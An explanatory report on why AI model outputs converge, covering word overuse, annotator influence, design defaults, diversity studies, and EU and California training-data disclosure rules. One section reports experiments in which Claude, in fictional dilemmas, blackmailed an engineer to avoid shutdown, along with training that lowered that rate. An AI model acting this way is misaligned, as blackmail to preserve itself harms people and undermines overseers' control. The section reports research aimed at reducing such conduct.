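Juzek and Ward (2025) got a clearer result from a larger experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first listed words that Llama 3.2 used more after chat training, such as "nuanced", which rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa, to compare abstracts with many or few of the listed words. With careless answers excluded, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

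Reinforcement learning can magnify even this slight preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With the β of 0.02 used to train InstructGPT, the ideal result would multiply the odds of the preferred version over the other by about 120. With β at 0.1, the factor would be only 2.6. Real training stops well short of the ideal, and the two abstracts differed in many words, so the calculation shows only that a slight preference could be enough to matter.

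The experiment doesn't settle where "delve" came from. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained it, because so many people already knew its reputation. They also had no comparison group in Europe or North America, so they couldn't test whether Africans liked the words more than other people do. They leave open whether the cause is dialect, the workers' youth, or the task itself, since people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

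Their case against demonstrations as the cause of overused words is weaker. They set this stage aside because nobody had shown that it leads to such words. Parikh later found that demonstrations do the most to move models toward the same one-word answers, which is a reason to look at this stage again.

Chooi (2026) tested the regional explanation more directly in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria between Meta's releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared pairs of neighboring words in the models' output with samples of Nigerian and American English. Chat training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also used fewer contractions after chat training, as formal Nigerian English does.

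This is suggestive, but Meta has not confirmed Chooi's inference that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi acknowledges that the two samples of English may also differ in genre. The typical American word pairs included "do you" and "I was", which sound like conversation, while the Nigerian ones included "such as" and "should be", which sound like essays, so the method may have measured formality more than region.

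The Nigerian sample had only five word pairs containing "delve" itself, though this rate was four times as high as in the American sample. A word in running text normally belongs to two pairs, so the five pairs could come from as few as three uses. After chat training, Llama 3.1 also used "delve" more often than Llama 2 did, although Llama 3.1 probably had no Nigerian annotators. Chooi draws no firm conclusion about the word.

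Evidence from other languages also makes a purely regional explanation less likely. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that chat models favor words for the same few ideas, such as "emphasize" and "innovative", in very different languages. A habit of Nigerian English would not obviously cause this, though models may carry a preference they learned in English into other languages.

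Other mannerisms are also hard to trace. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that people's rankings are probably the main source of a common AI habit, denying one thing to assert another, but it acknowledges that this extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a similar construction in Mandarin and found that commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of 12 versions of small open models used it less than 0.5 times, and the group included versions fine-tuned on demonstrations and on preferences, so those two kinds of training don't always produce the habit. The cause may be something particular to the commercial models, such as their undisclosed data.

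### How far the lessons carry

A company can't write a demonstration for every situation, so it matters whether a model applies what it learned elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

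| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Demonstrations of good conduct alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that conduct worked far better. The advice examples did as well as the largest set with a small fraction of the text, even though the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma in them. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader behavioral audit.

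Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs helped too. In a separate test, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover particular scenarios and can't rule out harmful behavior in others. They also acknowledge that the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable.

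Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not carry over to the wider audit. Training on some other datasets did, so good generalization seems possible, but the researchers had to try many datasets to find them, and they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. Their models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully made the two match.

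These experiments measured serious misconduct, so they don't show whether training a model on polite, impersonal answers about cooking and software also changes how it discusses religion or politics. Parikh's results make it plausible that demonstrations affect content as well as tone, but they involved one-word answers about trees, which are very different from political opinions.

### Published values and unnoticed ones

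Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, so anyone can read it and object to a particular passage. But training on it still involves choices that the text doesn't settle. In the advice experiment, the most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. The misbehavior rate was 19 percent without this step and about 1 percent with it, so the result depended heavily on Claude's own judgment of what fit the constitution.

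Kutasov and colleagues also had many of the stories show an AI with good "mental health", meaning that it sets healthy boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many therapists would approve of these ideals, but a different tradition might have put duty or self-sacrifice first.

Values that enter through style are harder to dispute because nobody has to state them. LIMA's rule against "I" and "my" removed much of the personal experience from its examples, though the paper did not argue that personal experience is a poor basis for advice. Similarly, InstructGPT's contractors had no published instruction to prefer "delve".

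Developers can find some of these habits by counting phrases. Meta's Llama 3 team looked for overused phrases in its training data, such as "I'm sorry", and adjusted how often they appeared. But developers can't use a list of common phrases to find which questions are treated as settled in the demonstrations.

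## Whether outputs are converging and whether exemplars are the cause

AI outputs can become more alike in three ways, and any of them can happen without the others. One model's outputs may lose variety, different models may come to resemble each other, or people who use AI may produce more similar work. Suppose ten image generators each have one style, and all ten styles differ. Each generator's pictures would look alike, but a gallery with pictures from all ten would look varied. If all ten used the same twenty styles instead, each would produce varied pictures, but it would be hard to tell which generator made which picture.

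Most studies turn the outputs into embeddings and compare them in pairs. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the outputs have little in common. The number means little without a comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ.

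### Interface designs from 15 models

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on web and app design. Each model produced 160 interface designs from 80 pairs of briefs. Both briefs in a pair asked for the same type of page with the same goal, but for different kinds of business. The models chose the layout, fonts and colors. The researchers also collected human designs for the same briefs.

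To compare two designs, they matched similar sections of the pages and scored the colors separately. They trained the scorer to ignore changes in wording, icons and spacing, and to react when parts of the layout moved or disappeared. In a check against people's judgments, it rated a "distinct" pair above a "not distinct" pair about 85 percent of the time. The table shows average distinctiveness, which is 1 minus similarity:

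| Comparison | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief | 0.592 (models from two companies) | 0.764 (a person and a model) |
| Paired briefs | 0.581 (one model's two designs) | 0.902 (two human designs) |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.811 (one model's two designs) | – |

Changing the business in the brief changed a design about as much as switching to another company's model did. Designs for unrelated tasks differed much more, so the models were not producing the same page for every task.

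The human figures are harder to interpret. The first row shows that human designs look unlike AI designs, but not that people differ more from one another, because the benchmark doesn't compare two people's designs for the same brief. The figure could still be 0.764 if every designer had used the same unusual layout. The second row compares each model with itself, while the two human designs may come from different people. Rusia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often one designer repeats an idea.

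The designers also worked from exemplars, adapting designs from public galleries that included Behance, where designers show their work, and one run by Kombai, the researchers' employer. The variety in their work therefore partly reflects the variety in those galleries. The models had no gallery and no instructions to be original, so a fairer test would give both groups the same references. Kombai sells AI design software, so the researchers have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models repeat themselves.

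The comparisons among models don't depend on the human designs, and they show why the different kinds of variety need separate measurements. Among models given the same brief, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most distinctive (0.646), but it varied least across paired briefs (0.472). It still ranks first among the models because the benchmark's overall score weights distinctiveness from other models nine times as heavily as variation across briefs. That weighting might suit a client who needs one website better than someone who visits hundreds of sites made with the same model.

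Some repetition in interface design is useful, since people can find their way around a settings page more easily if it resembles others they know. Every model met more than 90 percent of its briefs' requirements, and the best met 99.2 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for the human designs. These requirements covered a page's content and controls but not its ease of use, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the more varied human pages worked as well.

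### The purple interface

In August 2025 Adam Wathan, the creator of the web design toolkit Tailwind CSS, apologized online for "making every button in Tailwind UI bg-indigo-500 five years ago", which he said was why every AI-made interface was now indigo too. Zuo, in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics*, describes the post as a joke, but many people found the explanation plausible.

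According to *AI Color Trend*, tutorials and open-source projects copied the indigo examples, AI developers collected those pages as training data, and the models learned that indigo was the normal choice. If so, the buttons Wathan chose to show off a toolkit became an exemplar set, though nobody had picked them to teach a model what good design looks like.

There is good evidence that Claude had a habit of using purple in its designs. Rajasekaran (2025) says in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, that without guidance Claude often produced simple designs with white and purple backgrounds. The guide describes such choices as "on distribution", meaning typical of the training data. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, an add-on for Claude, is meant to avoid "predictable purple gradients".

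The evidence that Wathan's buttons caused the purple is much weaker. *AI Color Trend* asserts the chain of events without testing it. The sample instructions in Anthropic's guide tell Claude to use Tailwind for part of the styling, so the guide's examples can't show whether the purple would appear without Tailwind. Those examples also involve backgrounds and gradients, while the joke was about buttons. Zuo suggests that purple caught on partly because people associate it with technology and mystery. If designers already liked purple, web pages would have contained plenty of it even without Wathan's buttons.

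Researchers could test whether the indigo in Tailwind's examples makes models default to purple by training two copies of a small model on the same web code, but changing that indigo to green for one of them. If that model defaulted to green, the examples would be a cause. If it still defaulted to purple, other pages or later training would be more likely causes.

### From purple to off-white

Claude's later designs had a different default. Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* quotes Kyle Chayka of the *New Yorker*, who noticed beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and large serif typefaces in work made with Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool. *Claude prompting best practices*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's advice, describes the same look, calling it good for magazines and portfolios but wrong for dashboards and financial products.

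The change makes it less likely that old web pages alone determine a model's default. Wathan's buttons were still on the web when Claude's designs turned cream, so later training or written instructions can evidently outweigh a habit learned from those pages.

*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* reports some of Claude Design's instructions, which discourage gradient backgrounds and several overused typefaces, including Inter and Roboto. When nothing else guides the design, they call for Helvetica and subtly tinted whites. This might explain some of the pale backgrounds, but not the serif type or the orange. Claude's own branding uses a similar off-white and orange, so Anthropic's taste may have influenced the model, though the resemblance doesn't show how.

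*AI Has Come for Serif Fonts* suggests that the fashion also reinforces itself because developers train models on other models' output. The article includes Claude's explanation of why it uses serifs, but this is weak evidence because a model has no reliable record of why its training gave it a habit.

Telling a model to avoid a cliché may simply produce another. According to *Claude prompting best practices*, asking Claude not to use cream moves it to another fixed palette. In an invented example, a model chooses purple 60 percent of the time, cream 30 percent and other colors 10 percent. If a user forbids purple and the remaining choices keep their proportions, the chance of cream becomes

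0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 75 percent.

The new favorite is even more dominant than the one the ban removed. Real models may not keep the same proportions, but Anthropic's guide reports a similar problem with typefaces. One set of instructions in the guide tells Claude to avoid common typefaces such as Inter, then warns that it still tends to converge on others, such as Space Grotesk. Another set recommends Space Grotesk.

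*Claude prompting best practices* recommends either describing a specific alternative to the model's default or having Claude propose four options before it builds anything. Describing an alternative replaces the default with the user's taste, while asking for options at least shows the user other possibilities.

People may also avoid a style because they recognize it as an AI default. Simson, in *The vibes are off*, writes that the designer Naz Hamid changed a personal website to avoid terracotta and serifs, in case visitors thought AI had made it. Hamid, quoted in Pixel Envy, chose blues inspired by blueprints and denim. A study of AI output alone would miss the variety that such designers add.

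### Many answers to one prompt

The best-known evidence for text is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). In its main example, 25 language models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, and the paper reports that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also found that answers to a set of open-ended requests from real users were similar, both from the same model and across different models.

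Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They found more than two clusters for every topic, though answers about time were among the least varied. Claude then labeled the metaphors in each of the 750 answers about time. Of these answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap.

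These results correct the original study's description of the answers more than its conclusion. In a set of those answers from 43 models, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and 3.3 percent mentioned weaving. One dominant idea with a few rare alternatives is arguably more uniform than two clusters of similar size. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they point out that the alternatives already appear in the answers, so a prompt might bring them out.

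Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline Jiang and colleagues used, which was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, with a median similarity of only about 0.11. They instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold in the original study. In that study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

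The original study also lacked a human baseline. People have compared time to a river for centuries, so a group of people asked for a metaphor for time might also favor a single one. A fair test would compare 50 answers from a model with one answer from each of 50 people.

Neuroscience News reports a study in which AI answers to creativity tests resembled one another significantly more than human answers did, though a single AI answer often outscored the average person's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work by Wright and colleagues that found less variety in language models' outputs than in a basic web search.

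Some repetition is visible without embeddings. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. According to *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tested six language models, each model's ten most frequent words made up an average of 25.5 percent of the words it gave. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. A model can do well on the test while giving much the same answer to everyone, because the words within each answer may still be very different from each other.

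### Picture and caption loops

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Arend Hintze and colleagues connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to a model that writes captions. The generator drew a picture, the second model described it, and the description became the next prompt. Across 700 runs, the pictures settled into about a dozen motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and gothic cathedrals, even though the starting prompts varied.

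In a loop of captioning and image generation, each caption leaves out some of the picture, and the generator fills the gaps with its default output. Repeating this many times magnifies defaults that would be hard to notice in a single picture. The loops are good evidence that such defaults exist, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, where a person writes each prompt. People who took turns drawing and describing pictures would also lose details, and might settle on familiar scenes too. The experiment didn't vary the training images, so it can't link the lighthouses to a particular exemplar set.

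### Works by people who use AI

People choose, edit and reject what a model suggests, so similar suggestions don't necessarily lead to similar work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by asking 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for one short idea for a story, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

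| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here includes how well the story suited its audience and how likely a publisher would be to develop it into a book. The increases in similarity are small on the full scale of 0 to 100, but the scores of people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points. Access to one idea raised similarity by about a tenth of that range.

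Less creative writers, as measured by the Divergent Association Task, benefited most. With up to five AI-generated ideas, their stories scored as much as 26.6 percent higher for writing quality. The most creative writers gained little. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a good reason to use AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

All the suggestions came from one model. If writers had used ten models with different tendencies, their stories might have diverged more, though evidence that models resemble one another suggests the increase could be modest. The experiment also covered only one short task, so it can't show whether writers would tire of the model's ideas over time.

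*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026, preprint) combines 61 results from 19 studies of people who worked with AI. A later version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average increase in similarity at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would score higher than an unassisted one 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this a small effect that could matter because so many people use similar systems. The effect persisted in their sensitivity tests, and publication bias did not explain it.

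Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* compared news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, tracking 20 words in each language that chat models overuse. The frequency of these words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average increase of 15.1 percent. The frequency of similar words that chat models don't overuse fell by an average of 4.5 percent.

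The rise in 20 words suggests that AI vocabulary is entering the news, either because journalists use chat models or because they pick up the words elsewhere. But it doesn't show that writing has become less varied, since a writer can add new words without giving up old ones. News topics also changed between the two periods, and the eight declines show that the trend isn't universal.

### How later training narrows a model

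Many researchers blame similar outputs on the training that turns a pre-trained language model into an assistant. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from people's choices reduces variety both among answers to the same request and across answers to different requests.

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training, to study the role of training data. Two lines of models went through the same kinds of training with different data. The Think line, meant for reasoning, first learned from about 2.3 million example answers written by two AI models. The Instruct line, meant for chat, used answers from more sources. A third line skipped example answers and went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

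For 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the meanings differed. The base model is the version before any of this training, and the changes are percentages of its variety:

| Line | Demonstrations | Preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
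| No demonstrations | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two lines lost variety at different stages but ended at nearly the same level. The researchers conclude that the data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it goes.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the Instruct line started from the Think model after that model's training on demonstrations. Its outputs had already become less varied when it was trained on the broader set, and it then recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. This is evidence that different demonstrations can restore some variety, but the two sets differed in several ways, including whether the answers showed their reasoning, and retraining itself may have had an effect.

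Some of the loss of variety does not harm users. A model that solves a math problem correctly every time gives less varied answers than one that makes different mistakes. Correct answers accounted for less than 10 percent of the loss on one coding test, but 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

The trade-off is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, and training reduced this to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred a trained model's story to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. In the Think line, the stories' wording became much more varied even as their meanings became more similar, so counting different words would not have revealed the growing similarity in meaning.

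### Changing a few examples

The clearest test of whether exemplars cause convergence is *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026), which changes only a few of them. The researchers fine-tuned the same small Llama model several times on 950 of LIMA's demonstrations plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format, "[topic] is a…", but did not cover the five topics in the test, such as time and doubt. For most of those topics, the fine-tuned model still clearly favored one comparison that the examples had not supplied.

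Further runs added one metaphor per topic to the training data and changed nothing else. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of answers. When it used the sixth most frequent comparison, that one appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. The model did not pick up metaphors about food at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", it still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers.

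Fortier and colleagues taught a model the food metaphor for time by repeating it five to seven times in the fine-tuning set. Those copies made up less than 1 percent of the set, although training went through the set up to 15 times. This result is an exception to their conclusion that demonstrations can amplify a preference but not introduce one. A developer who used one odd phrase in a few answers could therefore create a habit in the model without noticing.

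The experiment is consistent with a modest version of the indigo story. If a model already finds indigo buttons plausible, a few admired examples could make them its default, while a rarer color might need more repetition. But Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors rather than interfaces, and they fine-tuned only one small model. They also didn't test changing the style of the whole set, as a developer does by hiring different writers.

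None of these experiments involved pictures. Meta varied the number of photographs used to fine-tune Emu, but measured the appeal of the results rather than their variety. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one image model on sets of equal size chosen by different groups of people, then generate many pictures from each prompt with each copy. If each copy's pictures looked alike but differed from those of the other copies, exemplars would explain each copy's particular look but not the loss of variety.

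### What the base model already prefers

Fortier and colleagues also tested three models before any fine-tuning. When they asked only for a metaphor about time, the Llama model gave varied answers, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, it compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers. With the same opening, OLMo compared time to a thief in 85 percent of its answers, and Qwen did so in 76 percent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

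Fine-tuning therefore can't be the only source of these preferences. Models may agree because developers train them on many of the same web pages. Newer web pages also contain text from chat models, so a "base" model may already have seen many examples of how an assistant answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this could be why Qwen needed less prompting to converge.

They argue more broadly that convergence may arise naturally from the way language models learn, but the experiments don't establish this. In pre-training, as in training on demonstrations, a model gets the lowest error by matching the variety in its data, not by repeating one answer. The varied answers to the plain request show that pre-training had not erased the alternatives. A helpful opening seems to select a narrower kind of text, but it is unclear why that text is so narrow. In a preliminary analysis, how often comparisons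 appeared in the training data did not by itself predict which topics would converge.

They also compared models at different stages of fine-tuning and found that similarity between answers was already high after training on demonstrations and changed little afterward. For most requests, average similarity was above 0.7. But Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas, using the same embedding model and collection of requests. The metaphor results are stronger evidence because they come from counting the ideas themselves.

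### Raters who like the typical

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to prefer familiar text, and found signs of this in an existing set of ratings. They write the reward in roughly this form:

reward(x) = quality(x) + α log p(x),

where p(x) is how likely the original model was to write answer x, and α measures how much raters favor typical text. Combined with the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far, this gives

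new probability of x ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(x) / β).

As before, a smaller β lets the model move further. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Two answers of equal quality that started at odds of 4 to 1 would end at 16 to 1, so the likelier answer's share would rise from 80 to 94 percent. The raters in this account have no agenda and may not notice that they favor the familiar answer.

This would explain why models with different raters narrow in similar ways, but it can't explain all of the narrowing, because the Think line lost most of its variety while learning to imitate demonstrations, before any training on preferred answers. Demonstrations also had the largest effect in Parikh's comparison of one-word answers.

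### Sampling and prompting

A model can also seem more repetitive because of how developers draw answers from it. The main setting is temperature, T, which changes the probability of each possible next word:

new probability of x ∝ p(x)^(1/T).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. With two options at odds of 4 to 1, the favorite appears 80 percent of the time at T = 1, 91 percent at T = 0.6 and 67 percent at T = 2. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, although the developers of the base model recommend 1.0. Using one setting made the comparison consistent, but 0.6 probably made all the answers look less varied than they would at 1.0.

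Raising the temperature is a crude remedy because it makes unsuitable words more likely along with interesting ones. *CreativityNeuro* averages word repetition over three temperatures, two of them 1 or higher, so low temperature was not the main cause of the repetition it found. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) likewise argues that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety, and counts variety only when the extra outputs are valid and useful.

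Changing the prompt may increase variety more than changing the sampling method. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, partly because a sampling method meant to increase variety had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one method doesn't rule out others, and found that changes to the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. Karouzos and colleagues also claim that adjustments after training can't solve the problem alone, but the main adjustment they tested was making a reasoning model answer without its reasoning.

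The improvements have limits. Rusia and colleagues cite two studies of prompting, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, in which one model's separately generated outputs still varied less than people's work. Prompting also depends on the user knowing that other answers are available. Someone who asks for a website and gets an attractive cream page has little reason to ask for another.

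## What the law and documentation standards require to be disclosed

Companies that release generative models in the European Union or California must now publish a summary of their training data. Researchers had earlier proposed more detailed, voluntary standards for documenting datasets. The legal rules mostly concern where data came from, so a company can follow them without revealing whose taste shaped its model.

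### Six facts about an exemplar set

To judge an exemplar set, a reader needs to know:

1. who chose the examples or wrote the rules for choosing them
2. what written criteria they used
3. who rated the items
4. how much the raters disagreed
5. what threshold an item had to reach
6. how much weight the set had in training.

This is an informal test, not an existing standard. The sixth fact matters because a set can have more influence than you would expect from its size, as GPT-3's reference texts did.

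Even well-documented projects rarely disclose all six facts. Meta published its criteria for Emu's photographs but little about the annotators. SAC's documentation describes the likely tastes of its volunteers, while LAION-Logos has almost no documentation.

### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are for language datasets. Google researchers followed in 2022 with data cards, structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise. These are the questions in each that come closest to the six facts:

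| Fact | Datasheet | Data statement | Data card (Google's template) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Who created and funded the dataset? | What are the backgrounds of the people who wrote the annotation guidelines? | Who published the dataset? |
| Criteria | How did the makers draw a sample from a larger set? | Why did they select these texts? | What were the rules for including and excluding data? |
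| Who rated | Who took part, and what were they paid? | What are the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class and training? | How many annotators were there, and what were their expertise and location? |
| Disagreement | Are there errors or noise? | – | How did the makers settle disagreements? |
| Threshold | Only as part of the sampling method | Only as part of the reasons for selection | Only as part of the selection rules |
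| Weight in training | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because these standards describe datasets, and how much weight a dataset carries depends on the model. The model's documentation can provide this information. For example, the Stable Diffusion model cards list how many training steps used each subset of LAION's images.

These standards are voluntary. A study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, found that only 44.2 percent of models had a model card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites this study and assesses the newer legal disclosures.

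*LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, includes a datasheet that shows what a completed one can disclose. LAION started with more than 50 billion images in Common Crawl and kept 5.8 billion, based on how well each image matched its caption. The match had to have a CLIP score above 0.28 for English captions and at least 0.26 for captions in other languages. The datasheet lists Hugging Face and Stability AI as funders and states that unpaid researchers and developers did the work, without crowdworkers. It also warns against using the uncurated dataset in any product.

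Other answers are less informative. When asked whether the sample represents the larger set and how it checked, LAION gives the number of images but doesn't answer the question. It also states that "no preprocessing or labelling is done", although it had filtered the images with CLIP and tagged some for watermarks or sexual content.

The LAION-5B datasheet's answers about how LAION collected, processed and used the data don't mention the aesthetic predictor. This isn't necessarily an error, because the datasheet describes the whole dataset and the aesthetic subsets were selected later. But anyone who read only the datasheet would not learn whose taste shaped the subset used for Stable Diffusion, so each later selection needs its own documentation.

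### The European training summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in and sets out the timetable:

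- The duty began on August 2, 2025, for models released from that date.
- The Commission's AI Office could enforce it from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- Companies have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

The summary has to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The form has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private data, web pages, user data and AI-generated data. A final section covers other sources, such as data that people labeled for the company or human feedback used in reinforcement learning. Companies must describe this data, but they don't have to disclose how many people produced it, what instructions those people had or how often they agreed with each other.

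The Commission deliberately left most of the relevant details out of the form. According to its notice, the form protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources, only a very broad size range for each type of data. The largest range for images is "more than 1 billion". If Meta had released Emu under these rules, its 2,000 photographs would not have been visible within a total 550,000 times as large.

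Companies that train on part of a large public dataset must indicate their "general approach" to choosing that part. However, a dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type used in training. For a model trained on 1 billion public images of similar file size, the cutoff would be 30 million images. LAION's subset of images scoring 6 or more has 12 million, so a company that used only this part of LAION's data would not have to name it. Because the threshold is based on size, it can exclude exemplar sets, which are often small but influential.

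The disclosure form may also not cover AI models used to grade training data. Companies must name the general-purpose models whose output they trained on, but not models they used only to "clean or enrich data". A filter like FineWeb-Edu's, which was trained on Llama 3's grades, arguably falls under this exception. If so, a company could select its training data by another model's standard for good writing without having to name that model.

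In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). On August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*) and concerned security and copyright. The coverage doesn't mention how companies choose data for quality.

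### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, now Civil Code section 3111, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again after each substantial change, which can include fine-tuning.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that developers must disclose. They include the sources or owners of the data, its size and purpose, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The most relevant topic for exemplar sets is whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why. A developer answering honestly might say it wanted more attractive pictures, but the law doesn't expressly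 require it to define "attractive" or describe the raters.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak, is too vague, and would take xAI's property by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from.

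On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. As of November 28, it had not published a decision, and the law remained in force. The appeal is only about whether to suspend enforcement while the lawsuit continues, so the decision will not settle the constitutional questions.

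### What companies have filed

European summaries show how four companies describe quality and the people who judge it: Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Adobe's 2025 summary for Firefly Image Model 5.

| Company | Filtering | People who rated or created data |
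|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For duplicates, watermarks, safety, "quality" and "aesthetics" | None mentioned |
| Midjourney | Removal of "low quality images", among other steps | "Human-provided annotations" and "preference data", no details |
| OpenAI | For "quality and safety" | Vendors and "experienced professionals", no details |
| Adobe | For harmful or disallowed content | Content moderators only |

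None of the four gives a quality threshold, a measure of disagreement or the size of the fine-tuning set, and none identifies the people who decided what counted as good.

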